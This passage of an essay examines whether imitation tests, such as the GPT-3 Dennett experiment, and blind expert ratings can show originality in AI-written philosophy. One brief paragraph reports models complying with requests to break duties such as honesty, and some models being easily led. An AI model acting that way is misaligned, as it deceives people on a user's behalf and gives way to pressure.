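The experts' 51% success rate depends partly on how many answers they had to choose from. If each expert had seen only Dennett's answer and one typical machine answer, and had favoured Dennett's in the same proportion as before, they would have been right about 81% of the time (51 ÷ (51 + 12)). This is a rough estimate, because nobody ran that version of the test and real judges might behave differently with fewer options.

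The experts' ratings showed the same pattern, averaging 3.5 for Dennett's answers and 2.3 for the machine's. The machine's average is close to "a little like what Dennett might say". Dennett's is only halfway between "somewhat like" and "a lot like", so even the real answers did not strike the experts as obviously his.

The experts' accuracy also varied widely between questions. On the easiest question, 20 of the 25 experts picked Dennett's answer, and on the hardest only 5 did. On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the machine answers than chose Dennett's. The experts made about 122 wrong choices in total. Three of the 40 machine answers accounted for 30 of these, while most of the others fooled very few experts.

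Schwitzgebel later found that he had miscounted when trimming three of the 40 machine answers, leaving two too long and one slightly too short. One of the long answers was for the hardest question and received eight votes. The other two answers were for the second- and third-easiest questions. He concluded that leaving out all three questions would make no material difference. The experts' average on the remaining seven supports this, since it would still be at least 47%.

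### The question about robots

The hardest question was whether people could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and whether humans differ importantly from something like a chess-playing machine, to which we can attribute beliefs as a convenient fiction. The experts voted as follows.

| Answer, in summary | Experts choosing it |
|---|---|
| Dennett: today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they cannot act on them | 5 |
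| Machine: some existing robots already have beliefs and desires | 11 |
| Machine: a chess computer differs from a person, but not by having special inner representations | 8 |
| Machine: building such a robot would be very difficult but not impossible | 1 |
| Machine: you should build a robot that has beliefs and desires | 0 |

Dennett replied that having beliefs requires being able to act on them, which our smart machines cannot do because they are not autonomous agents. He added that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still the old-fashioned one, to "have a baby". The most popular machine answer was the opposite: "I think that some of the robots we've built already do [have beliefs]". It cited the work of Rodney Brooks at MIT, whose robots were acquiring abilities "that require the attribution of cognitive sophistication".

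The experts had good reason to prefer the machine's answer. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett was famous for the view that to have beliefs and desires is just to be something whose actions we can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The best way to predict a chess program's next move is to suppose that it wants to protect its queen and believes the queen is under threat, so by that standard the program has beliefs. Dennett also liked to mention Brooks's robots during those years. In The Splintered Mind's *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), Schwitzgebel suggests that the machine's answer was arguably more faithful to Dennett's writings than Dennett's own. The machine's answer restated a position Dennett had defended for years, so it was not a new argument.

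Schwitzgebel's two accounts of Dennett's reply differ somewhat. In 2022 he reported that Dennett wished he had added a sentence, because he still regarded chess computers as very limited agents of a sort, whose behaviour we can predict by attributing beliefs to them. This makes the reply sound incomplete. In 2025 Schwitzgebel described it as reflecting Dennett's much greater scepticism about AI late in his career. The experts may have been looking for a view that Dennett had partly abandoned, or one he still held but had expressed carelessly. Either way, some of their errors on this question were not failures to recognise his philosophy.

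The other question on which a machine answer won was about free will. Dennett replied that anyone who asks for reasons, and can consider whether they are persuasive, already has a kind of freedom they would hate to lose. He joked that without it, "We'd have to institutionalize you." Eleven experts preferred a machine answer that called the question complex and said that one kind of freedom is the absence of physical constraint. Philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism, as Dennett did, often begin this way. The machine answer is much less interesting as philosophy than Dennett's, which tries to show the questioner that being able to ask the question already settles it.

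Some blog readers complained that Dennett's answers to these two questions were phrased so oddly that they seemed computer-generated. One reader thought the line about having a baby was a glitch, while another called it delightfully clever and picked the right answer because of it.

### The check for copying

When the team presented their first results, some listeners objected that fine-tuning might have made the model repeat long passages from Dennett's books. In that case, experts who attributed the model's answers to Dennett would have been recognising his own writing. Schwitzgebel describes two checks for such copying in *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (The Splintered Mind, 2022).

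The team first ran the machine answers through Turnitin, a program universities use to detect plagiarism, after adding the fine-tuning texts to its collection. Turnitin searches for unusual strings of words and is also designed to detect paraphrases. It found an overall similarity of 5%, and anything below 10% to 15% is ordinary for honest work. It matched none of the passages to the fine-tuning texts.

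Turnitin does not disclose its method, so the team also searched for exact matches between the machine answers and Dennett's texts. They found five strings of seven or more words and sixteen of six words. The longest, at eleven words, was mostly the title of Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. Others were stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question". None had distinctive philosophical content. One of the longer matches, "figure out what it ought to do", occurs in the answer about robots that no expert chose, so the copied words did not help in that case.

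This is good evidence that the model did not recite Dennett, but weaker evidence that it did not reuse his ideas. One of its answers about free will describes *Freedom Evolves*, which Dennett published in 2003, as a book he is working on that will appear next year. The answer reads like a remark from 2002, yet no six consecutive words of it match the fine-tuning texts. If the search can miss an outdated announcement, it could easily miss a borrowed argument in new wording. A reader of the blog also asked how much Dennett's own ten answers repeated his earlier work, which would have been a useful comparison.

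### Dennett's reaction and the limits of the test

Dennett told Vice that most of the machine answers were "pretty good", though a few were nonsense or plainly failed to capture his views and arguments. He said the best few expressed "something I would sign on to without further ado". Dennett was the person best placed to judge the answers' content, but he was judging whether they agreed with him, not whether they contained anything new.

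Dennett called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" that could do great damage, and he wanted laws against some of its uses. He was talking about dangers that he thought copyright could not fully deal with, so the word "plagiarist" may be fairer than the Turnitin result suggests. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reports that he published an article in *The Atlantic* in 2023 arguing that lawmakers should prohibit what he called "counterfeit people". Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests, based on his memoir, that this experiment may have contributed to his unease.

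The team drew modest conclusions. "We didn't create another Daniel Dennett," Schwitzgebel told Vice. He stressed that the experiment was not a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to work out whether it is human. The experts saw single short answers and could not ask follow-up questions. He had no doubt that in a longer exchange they would soon have realised they were not talking to Dennett. He also wrote that the results by no means show that the model thinks like a philosopher. But he found it striking that the model could synthesise new Dennett-like prose that experts often mistook for Dennett's own, and he thought machines might before long produce texts that prompt new philosophical ideas in their readers.

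The short format may have affected Dennett too. The philosopher P. D. Magnus commented that Dennett's reply about robots did not really answer the question. He wondered whether Dennett would have replied differently in an ordinary interview, where he would not have known that his words would appear beside a machine's. Another reader pointed out that readers of Dennett's books and papers would not expect him to be so brief and joking.

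That reader also suggested that if an expert had first selected the best quarter of the machine's answers, the judges might have done barely better than chance. Schwitzgebel agreed that their scores would probably have fallen, but doubted they would have fallen that far.

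## What an imitation test can and cannot show about originality

To pick out Dennett's answers, the experts compared each answer with what they knew of his views and writing style. If a machine answer had contained a good point about free will that Dennett had never made, an expert who noticed this would have had a reason to reject the answer. The ratings had the same drawback because they also measured likeness to Dennett. A new point could help an answer only if it was the sort of point the experts expected from him.

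Something like this may have happened to Dennett on the question about robots, where a machine answer that restated his earlier views beat his own. Only 20% of the experts picked his answer, compared with an average of about 55% on the other nine questions. But this is only one question, and it stands out because it was the hardest. His joke about having a baby may also have put some experts off.

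Researchers who build programs to make art and music ran into this problem earlier. In *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, Pease and Colton argue that an imitation test is a strange way to measure originality, since imitation is close to its opposite. They worry that it encourages programmers to produce pastiche. A photo-editing filter can make a picture look Impressionist without doing anything new. They also deny that failing such a test shows a lack of creativity. People can often tell a child's work from an adult's, but that alone doesn't show that the child is less creative.

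Some evidence, however, suggests that a machine may need a certain amount of novelty to pass an imitation test. Pease and Colton describe work by Pearce and Wiggins, who asked listeners to tell machine-composed music from human compositions. The listeners could identify machine pieces that were too strange or too predictable. The same might well be true of imitations of Dennett, who was fond of surprising examples. But many experts preferred a stock answer about free will to his livelier one, so they did not reliably penalise predictability.

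Boden (2010), in *The Turing test and artistic creativity*, views such tests more favourably. She holds that a few art and music programs have already passed a version of the Turing test, including Emmy, which composed in the style of Mozart, and she treats the musical examples as exploratory creativity. By the same standard, a Dennett model could be creative by applying his way of thinking to a case he never considered. Such an answer might pass the imitation test, but so might a summary of his last book, and the score would not show which kind of answer the judges had read.

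### How passing changes the odds

A small calculation makes the point more exact. All the numbers in it are invented. Imagine two kinds of system. A pure recombiner, for this purpose, only rearranges points that Dennett has already published. An original thinker also uses his published points but sometimes adds one that nobody has made before. Suppose that someone who knows nothing else about a system thinks there is a 20% chance that it is an original thinker, which means odds of 1 to 4. The system then passes an imitation test. The new odds are

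odds after passing = odds before × (chance that an original thinker passes ÷ chance that a pure recombiner passes).

| Type of question | Original thinker passes | Pure recombiner passes | Odds after passing | Chance that the system is original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of system do equally well | 50% | 50% | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Dennett has answered it many times | 30% | 60% | 1 to 8 | 11% |
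| Dennett has never discussed it | 60% | 20% | 3 to 4 | 43% |

If systems that can produce original arguments and systems that can only imitate existing ones pass an imitation test equally often, passing is not evidence of originality. This is true even if both kinds pass 95% of the time.

Passing an imitation test is evidence against originality when an original system would add ideas that reveal it isn't the philosopher. It is evidence for originality when a system that only recombines the philosopher's work would have too little material to pass, for example because the philosopher never wrote about the subject and a sensible answer requires going a step beyond their writings.

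With the numbers for familiar questions, an original thinker fails the test 70% of the time and a recombiner 40%, so by the same calculation, failing would raise the chance that the system is original from 20% to about 30%. This doesn't show that systems that fail are likely to be original, because the calculation leaves out systems that write nonsense, which also fail.

Nobody knows the real rates for the Dennett experiment, but the choice of questions suggests that a recombiner would have done at least as well as an original thinker.

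### Familiar questions, short answers and an old hand

Dennett had written books about consciousness, free will and religion, and the ten questions covered all three. According to Vice, one question asked what he found interesting or valuable in the work of David Chalmers, a philosopher of consciousness with whom he had disagreed in print for many years. A model trained on Dennett's books could do well on such questions by summarising the books. The list of matching word strings on The Splintered Mind shows that the machine answers included the phrase "in my book Breaking the Spell", a reference to his book on religion.

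The answers were also very short. A new idea can fit into a paragraph, and Gettier's story about the coins nearly does. But Gettier also had to state the definition he was attacking and defend the claim that Smith's belief was justified. One paragraph leaves little room for this, or for answering an objection. A model could do well in the experiment without having to keep an argument consistent over several pages.

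A philosopher who has one paragraph to answer a familiar question will usually summarise what he has said before. Nobody has reported how many of Dennett's ten answers contained a point that was new even to him. If none did, a machine could match them perfectly without any originality, by summarising Dennett's views as well as he did, which a good lecturer can sometimes do.

The experiment does support a more limited claim, that the model could use a philosopher's positions fluently and often aptly, a skill many philosophy students never quite acquire. It could choose a position that fitted the question and state it in new words, in a voice that many experts accepted. Dennett was also willing to endorse the best few answers, which is further evidence of this skill.

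A more recent imitation test suggests how far this skill can improve without better ideas. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Language models did the same task, working from the same detailed descriptions of what each passage should contain. The 28 writers then compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them, and never judged their own.

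When the models had only instructions and sample passages, these judges strongly preferred the human imitations, for closeness to the author's style and for quality. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model from 2024, separately on each of 30 authors' complete works. The estimated chance that a judge would choose the machine's passage rose to 74% for style and 58% for quality.

Both before and after fine-tuning, the models worked from descriptions of what should happen in each passage, so the change in the judges' preferences came mostly from the writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't measure the novelty of ideas, and they studied literary prose rather than philosophy. But their result suggests that if a future Dennett model fools more experts than the first one did, the reason might be better arguments or just fewer clichés.

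### From emulation to contribution

Some philosophers have drawn a larger conclusion from the Dennett experiment. Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, a draft paper about whether philosophy journals should accept machine-written work, mention it near the beginning. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Experts on Dennett had difficulty telling his words from the machine's.
2. So AI can already emulate analytic philosophers in a passable and compelling way.
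3. So it is only a matter of time before language models make their own contributions to academic philosophy.

The step from 1 to 2 is fair if "emulate" means writing short answers in a philosopher's manner. The step from 2 to 3 needs another premise, roughly that a system able to emulate a philosopher will, as it improves, start making points that were not in the work it learned from. The experiment provides no evidence for this premise because it did not test whether any answer contained such a point.

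Comparing models with students does little to support the premise. Young philosophers often begin by writing like their teachers and later develop ideas of their own, but some remain expert imitators. Those who move on have reasons to, such as objections from other philosophers and a thesis that has to say something new. Fine-tuning on Dennett's works contains nothing equivalent. It trains the model to predict Dennett's text, so getting better at that task means matching him more closely.

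Similarly, the scoring can't show whether a model has better ideas than Dennett. If a model imitated him perfectly, the experts would do no better than chance at telling its answers from his, whether or not it also had better ideas. A model whose better ideas made its answers less typical of him might get a lower score. Progress on the test is therefore a poor guide to when models will start to contribute to philosophy.

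Eva and colleagues' main argument does not depend on this prediction. They argue that journals should seriously consider an excellent philosophy paper by a machine if one appears, and they call it an open question whether AI can write one. They doubt that AI will soon produce full-length papers worth publishing, but they think it could write an original survey of an area that nobody has surveyed, and that it will become good at noticing when philosophers are talking past each other. Noticing this could produce real insight, as with the two sisters and their café. But it is a different ability from sounding like Dennett, and a test of it would have to give the model an unresolved dispute and ask what the two sides disagree about.

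### If experts cannot tell the difference

Defenders of the imitation test have a good reply to much of this. If experts cannot tell Dennett's answers from the machine's, they have no basis for saying that only his are original. Anyone who still says so seems to be judging by the name on the text. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) makes a parallel argument about a machine that behaves exactly like a conscious person. It argues that anyone who attributes consciousness only to the person has to introduce a criterion that goes beyond the evidence and apply it selectively.

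The reply is effective against one kind of critic, who admires a work but withdraws the praise on learning that a machine made it. Pease and Colton repeat anecdotes from Boden about art critics who did this. A philosopher who thinks a paragraph is profound until learning its source would also need to explain why the source matters.

The reply is weaker against other critics. The experts in the experiment picked Dennett's answers far more often than chance, so the actual data support the reply at best on particular questions. More importantly, people who can't tell who wrote two texts may still be able to tell the texts apart. On the question about robots, the experts could see that Dennett's answer contradicted the most popular machine answer, and many of them were wrong only about which one was Dennett's. Likewise, a teacher who has mixed up two unsigned essays may still see that one contains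 an argument that is new to her. Experts could be good at recognising new ideas even if they are bad at recognising authors, and the Dennett experiment tested only whether they could recognise the author.

Even if experts had compared the answers for originality and found no difference, this would show only that the machine was as original as Dennett was in those ten paragraphs, which is a low standard if he was repeating himself.

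A critic may also have good reasons to look beyond the text. Schwitzgebel and Pober, in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that sophisticated behaviour normally entitles people to assume that a being is conscious, but not when somebody has designed it to mimic the superficial features that people associate with consciousness. One can make a similar case about philosophical prose. A neat distinction in Dennett's voice is normally some evidence that the writer has thought about the problem, but it is weaker evidence when the writer is a program trained to reproduce his voice.

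According to Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), Schwitzgebel holds that if an expert human wrote a text, that is itself evidence that the view in it is worth thinking about, and better evidence than if a language model had written it.

This is a sensible way to decide what to read, especially for someone who is sent many philosophical theories, but it does not settle whether a particular argument is new. If a reader finds a good argument in a machine's text, and a careful search of earlier writing turns up no predecessor, the argument is historically new as far as anyone knows, even if the reader expected little from the text.

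### Redesigning the test

An imitation test could reveal more about originality if researchers changed the questions, the instructions to judges, or the length of the exchange.

**Questions the philosopher never addressed.** Researchers could find subjects that a living philosopher has not written about, then ask both the philosopher and the model about them. For example, someone who has written a great deal about promises between adults may never have discussed whether a person can break a promise to a dog. With no published answer to summarise, the model would have to work out which parts of the philosopher's view apply and how to answer where they give no guidance.

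Another version of the test would fine-tune the model on all but one of the philosopher's books, then ask it questions that the omitted book answers. Chakrabarty and colleagues similarly removed from the fine-tuning text the original passages that the writers and models were trying to match. But a commercial model was probably already trained on the book, or at least on reviews of it. A date-limited model, trained only on text written before the book was published, would avoid this problem.

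Asking human specialists to write imitations would also help. If Dennett scholars can extend his views to a new subject and the model can't, judges should find the scholars' answers more convincing. If the model does as well as the scholars, that is some evidence that it can extend a view and not only summarise one. But the judges would still be looking for the most typical answer, so an excellent but uncharacteristic idea could lose.

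Researchers could keep authorship hidden but ask judges which answer contains the best point they have not met before, instead of which answer is Dennett's. Judges would state the point in one sentence and name the closest earlier version they know of, or say that none of the answers contains a new point. The question asks for the best new point because the zip fastener argument would do well if judges looked only for novelty.

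This would take little work, since the 50 answers from the Dennett experiment already exist. The machine answer about robots that won the most votes would probably do badly, because experts would recognise Dennett's old position. Dennett's own answer might do better, or the judges might decide that a joke about having a baby isn't much of an argument. Either result would be better evidence about originality than the votes in that experiment were.

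The judges would need to be specialists. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers agreed moderately well about style and quality when they judged writing from the models that had not been fine-tuned. General readers hardly agreed at all, with scores of 0.10 and 0.08 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Even specialists can only report what is new to them, so someone would still have to search for earlier versions of the winning points.

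Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, complains that programs do well in Turing-style contests by fooling judges for a short time, partly by evading their questions. In a longer exchange, a judge can return to a question the other side has avoided. Pease and Colton suggest that judges of an art program might ask it to change the rules of Impressionism and draw something in the new style, or to show its best painting and explain why it is good. A judge of philosophy could ask a model what its most original claim is, who has come closest to making it before, and what would follow if it were false.

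Suppose a model claims that only the person who was wronged can forgive the wrongdoer. The judge objects that parents sometimes forgive a driver who has injured their child. The model could reply only that forgiveness is complicated, or it could argue that the driver wronged the parents too, by harming someone in their care. The judge then asks whether a neighbour who is fond of the child can also forgive the driver. Now the model has to explain why the parents can forgive and the neighbour can't, or give up its claim. A summary of familiar positions may be enough for the first reply, but it becomes less useful as the judge adapts each objection to the model's last reply. The exchange may also produce a distinction that neither side had drawn at the start.

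In *Computing machinery and creativity*, Berrar and Schuster (2014) likewise reject Turing-style tests of creativity and propose a procedure that follows creativity as it unfolds. Riedl's alternative is a test in which human evaluators set creative challenges. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the score is the average number of challenges passed per evaluator, and that the method takes an enormous amount of human work. It would also be laborious in philosophy, where a single good exchange could take an expert an afternoon.

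Schwitzgebel told Vice that a better Turing test would be an extended discussion with someone who understands how chatbots work. In 2022 it was reasonable to expect that this would expose the machine, but it is less reasonable now. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) describes an experiment by Jones and Bergen in which judges conversed with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had been told to adopt a suitable persona. The judges picked the model as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Judges in an extended exchange about philosophy would therefore do better to ignore who they are talking to and assess whether the replies improve the argument.

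The judges would also have to keep track of their own contributions, because a good objection often contains most of the answer to it. If a judge suggests that the parents were in some sense victims too, and the model then builds a theory of indirect victims, the judge deserves much of the credit, like the helpful adult in Boden's example. A second group of judges could use a transcript to check who introduced each idea.

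## What philosophers say when they rate or use AI systems

Researchers can also ask philosophers to score unsigned answers for qualities such as rigour and originality, or interview them about working with a chatbot. Because the philosophers don't have to guess who wrote what, sounding like a particular person is no advantage to an AI system, and an unexpected idea can raise its score instead of revealing that a machine wrote the answer.

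### Three years of blind ratings

In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) followed 16 people from 2023 to 2025. At the start, nine were philosophy students, four were professors, two were independent scholars and one was an editor.

Each year, these raters proposed questions they thought would best distinguish human answers from a machine's. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one of the questions, picked at random, and a language model answered them all. The raters then scored the unsigned answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities they had chosen together: accuracy, clarity, coherence, argumentative rigour, philosophical depth and originality.

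| Year | Model | Model's average score | Professors' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher than the professors on all six qualities. The gap was smallest for originality, where the model averaged 3.8 and the professors averaged 3.6. Originality was also the lowest-scoring quality for both.

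The professors' average score rose over the three years, although the same eleven people wrote the answers. The questions may have become easier, or the raters more generous. Neither would fully explain the model's gain of 1.5 points, since the professors gained only about half a point.

The originality result is inconclusive because each year's average comes from only 11 human answers. If the originality scores of those answers typically differed from their average by 0.7 points (an invented but plausible figure), the uncertainty from having so few answers would be about 0.7 ÷ √11, or 0.2 points, which is as large as the gap. The professors also may not have done their best work, since they could not choose a question in their own field and participants received only 40 yuan a year, or less than six US dollars.

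Meng and colleagues report no significance tests and no measure of how much the raters agreed, and they describe their data analysis as ongoing. Their preprint also charts completion times for people working with AI, a condition missing from its description of the method. The scores are therefore best treated as provisional.

### Learning what was missing, or moving the standard

The researchers also interviewed the raters every year. In 2023 one professor dismissed ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most participants had accepted it as an assistant for tasks such as collecting different philosophers' definitions of the sublime. In 2025 an undergraduate said that it was more reliable than some students at spotting formal fallacies. But that year, when its scores in the blind ratings overtook the professors', participants also became more convinced that it could not really do philosophy,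 and their questionnaire answers about its role in the subject became less favourable.

A later version of the study, by Yibo Meng, Bingyi Liu, Lyumanshan Ye and Yan Guan, appeared in workshop proceedings in 2026. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) quotes the study's main finding that, as participants recognised more formal competence in AI, they "sharpened the boundaries they drew around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking". Yet in the blind evaluations they credited AI with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers. Meng and co-authors call this a failure of expectation calibration, meaning that participants did not update their beliefs about AI to match their own scores.

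Weinberg, who edits the site Daily Nous, says one could interpret this as philosophers defensively changing the requirements whenever a machine is about to meet them. The kinder explanation preferred in the study is that using AI made the participants think harder about what philosophy involves. Weinberg suspects both explanations are partly right.

Some of what the participants said does sound like learning. One student attacked a model's argument about free will by drawing an absurd conclusion from it, and the model went back to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. The student could only have discovered this fault by arguing with the model, because raters in the blind test scored finished answers and could not object to them. He could therefore consistently give a model's answer a high score and still doubt that the model could respond well to an objection.

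Other remarks fit the less flattering interpretation better. One professor said that philosophy comes from living in the world, and that AI has no world and so no real philosophical problems. This would exclude any chatbot, whatever it wrote. *What AI philosophers lack* (Chiodo, 2026) similarly argues that AI philosophy cannot replace human philosophy because there is something it cannot have. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) criticises the idea that only the truths philosophers reach matter, not how they reach them. These may be good reasons to value human philosophy, but they don't show whether a particular argument is new, because a person could have made the same argument.

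But changing a standard can be legitimate, as it was when philosophers responded to Gettier's cases by looking for a fourth condition on knowledge. Someone who finds a machine's answer accurate, clear and rigorous but somehow empty may likewise conclude that the original list of qualities was incomplete. The change becomes suspicious when the only fault they can find in the answer is its source.

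The interview questions may have encouraged the participants to draw a boundary. One asked whether AI can truly "understand" philosophical concepts. Another asked for a metaphor other than "tool" and offered "mirror" and "puppet" as examples. This makes it less significant that a participant called AI "an excellent 'mirror'" and that the preprint adopted the image as its conclusion. But if the interviewers asked the same questions every year, the wording wouldn't explain why the answers changed.

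The simplest data that could distinguish learning from moving the goalposts would be a written record of each participant's standard from the start. In 2023 the researchers could have asked participants what an answer would have to do to count as genuine philosophical thinking, and in 2025 they could have asked other judges whether any of the model's answers did it. If some did, and the participants then added a requirement, they would at least have to explain what their original standard had missed.

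People who disagree about what a model can do can still see whether a prediction about it has failed. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024), a sceptic implied that ChatGPT would fail a puzzle about a boat, and another reader disproved this by showing that it could pass. The commenters still disagreed about the model's abilities. The sceptic posted a transcript of the newer model struggling with similar puzzles and kept his low opinion of it, while a third commenter suggested that developers may patch such puzzles once they become famous.

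Researchers could also include the 2023 answers, unsigned, in the 2025 test. Participants who had learned to notice a weakness should now give lower ratings to old answers that have it, including professors' answers. If they gave lower ratings only to answers labeled as machine-written, the label would explain the lower ratings better than the weakness would.

The student who had argued with the model about free will said that profound answers question what seems self-evident, while AI always works within a given framework. A further test could apply this standard to people too, by having raters score unsigned answers from professors and the model on whether they question what seems self-evident. If the professors did well and the model badly, the student would have identified a real difference. But a professor writing one short answer may also accept the question as it stands, and then the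 standard would exclude much ordinary human philosophy too.

The study also needed a comparison group, because the model changed every year while the participants gained experience and the public debate about AI shifted. Interviewing similar philosophers who rarely used AI would help show how much of the change came from using it.

### A list of complaints from 2024

An older set of interviews comes close to giving a standard that philosophers set in advance. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 departments at American universities. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and participants with little experience of language models tried GPT-4 on a topic of their choice.

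Some of the philosophers found models useful for teaching undergraduates or getting to know a subject, but none thought the models of the time could reliably help with the intellectually demanding parts of their work. Their descriptions of the models included "boring", "bland" and "cowardly".

Many of the complaints were about a lack of firm views. Models presented all sides of a question without judging between them, and avoided controversial subjects. When challenged, they apologised too readily and offered corrections that did not address the problem. A determined user could lead them to contradict themselves. They also retained nothing from previous sessions, so a philosopher had to start again each time.

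Participants also found the models passive, saying that they answered questions but did not ask any in return or admit to being puzzled. This complaint is the most relevant to originality, because the philosophers said their own ideas usually began when something in a conversation or text struck them as puzzling, incomplete or wrong. If a model only answers questions, the user has to notice the problem, but the model could still produce a new argument in reply.

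Ye and colleagues summarise these complaints as a lack of selfhood (stable views and memories) and a lack of initiative (the ability to set one's own goals). They suggest that different combinations of the two would suit different jobs. A model with stable views but little initiative could show how a committed opponent would react to a draft. One with initiative but no stable views could point out choices the writer had made without noticing.

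Some of this criticism seems not to apply to later models. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a test of leading models on 100 ethically difficult everyday situations. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a duty, such as a duty of honesty, while Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused, so not all current models are neutral. But a model can refuse to help someone lie without defending a theory of lying, and the GPT-5 models largely avoided moral language in their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach the most when instructed to favour either duties or consequences, so some models may still be easily led.

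Some evidence also suggests that AI systems have stable preferences. Daily Nous (2025) quotes a report in which Anthropic found that its Claude 4 model consistently preferred creative, helpful and philosophical interactions. This is a developer's account of its own product, although an outside organisation run by philosophers did part of the assessment. A preference for philosophical conversations also doesn't show that a model would return to a problem because the last solution seemed wrong.

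Memory looks like an easier problem. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, presents Pensatura, a prototype he is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It stores each argument with its premises and a statement of how they support the conclusion, so that later inquiries can use or challenge it. The system also looks for objections, which might make it less passive than a chatbot that waits for questions. These are the developers' own claims, and the prototype so far covers only philosophical questions about AI research. Clay is still asking philosophers to help work out when such a system's philosophy would count as a success.

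The complaint that models are dull has been more persistent. In October 2026, Strohmaier still complained that they dwell on minor, technical points. Nobody appears to have shown newer models to the same 21 philosophers and asked them about each of the 2024 complaints, which would show whether they withdraw a complaint once a model no longer has the fault.

A few of their reservations did not depend on what models could do. Many of the philosophers valued working through a problem themselves, and some wanted the ideas in their papers to be their own. They might find a model that produced brilliant new arguments less welcome than a weaker one.

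### What an originality rating measures

Everyone in the interviews knew they were talking about a machine. Blind ratings hide the author's name, but raters can sometimes still tell that a machine wrote the text. In 2023 a Paris business and technology school held a contest in which ChatGPT and the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven each wrote an essay on whether happiness is a matter of reason. According to Euronews (2023), ChatGPT got 11 out of 20 and Enthoven got 20. One of the two markers said that the opening words gave away who had written each essay. The raters in the study by Meng and colleagues had three years to learn what AI prose sounds like, so some may have recognised it too.

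A text's source can be a good reason to treat it differently. In *Filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, a commentary for Estonian radio, Laas compares hearing from Epicurus that the meaning of life is pleasure with hearing it from ChatGPT. Epicurus lived a life something like the listener's, which gives the listener some hope that his advice will work. This difference, like Schwitzgebel's reason for preferring to read human experts, affects how much trust a text deserves but not whether its argument is new.

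Researchers could measure how knowing the source affects originality scores by giving two groups of philosophers the same answer, telling one group that a professor wrote it and the other that a machine did. Apart from chance differences between the groups, any difference in their average scores would come from what they were told about the source.

Experts can also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to originality. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins* (2026) quotes a draft study in which 16 American law professors made 2,918 blind comparisons of short answers to questions about contract law. They preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time. Their preferences were consistent with one another, and the researchers tested how much of the pattern could be explained by features such as length, structure and tone. This is much firmer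 evidence of quality than the philosophy ratings, but it is weak evidence of novelty, because a student who asks about a contract usually needs a clear explanation of existing law, and an original theory might get in the way.

Moral philosophy raises the same problem. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) concludes that models can identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts. Someone can do both extremely well using only familiar considerations. Raters may also mark a well-organised answer of this kind generously for originality, because admiring one quality of a text makes it hard to judge the others coolly. The small originality gap in the 2025 ratings suggests that the raters separated these qualities to some extent.

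Instructions to the model can also lower its scores. Gameblog's *Bac de philo 2026* (2026) reports that a French philosophy teacher marked school-leaving exam essays by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Claude and ChatGPT got 11.5 out of 20, barely more than ChatGPT got in 2023. She found the analysis superficial, but the models had been told to write like a serious though modest 18-year-old.

Quick judgements may be particularly unfair to new ideas. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that people who casually rate ethical advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah has thought about long and earnestly. The same could happen to a machine's answer if the reasoning behind it is unfamiliar. Haste can also make a weak idea look original. One participant told Meng and colleagues that a model's combinations of concepts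 sounded novel at first, but on reflection had no coherent line of thought connecting them. Asking raters to score originality again a week later would help to detect both errors.

Language models could in principle supply more judgements, and they have read more than any human rater. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that newer models are typically better than older ones from the same company at judging philosophical arguments. It also describes a typical failure in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking very much. This failure would be serious in a model judging originality, which requires recognising that an unfamiliar argument works or that an impressive one is old.

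Even careful human raters can report only whether an argument seems new to them. Suppose a model argues against defining knowledge as justified true belief, using a story about someone who mistakes Plato for Socrates. Eleven raters know Gettier's story about the coins but not this one, and they give it 5 out of 5 for originality. The twelfth has read the story in Peter of Mantua and gives it 1. The average is about 4.7, although the argument isn't new.

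The lone dissenter here is the only rater who is right. In most rating studies, researchers would treat such a score as noise and add more raters, but another hundred raters who had not read Peter of Mantua would bring the average even closer to 5. For originality, it would be more useful to ask everyone who gave a low score to name the earlier source they had in mind.

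## Machine-written philosophy in contests and journals

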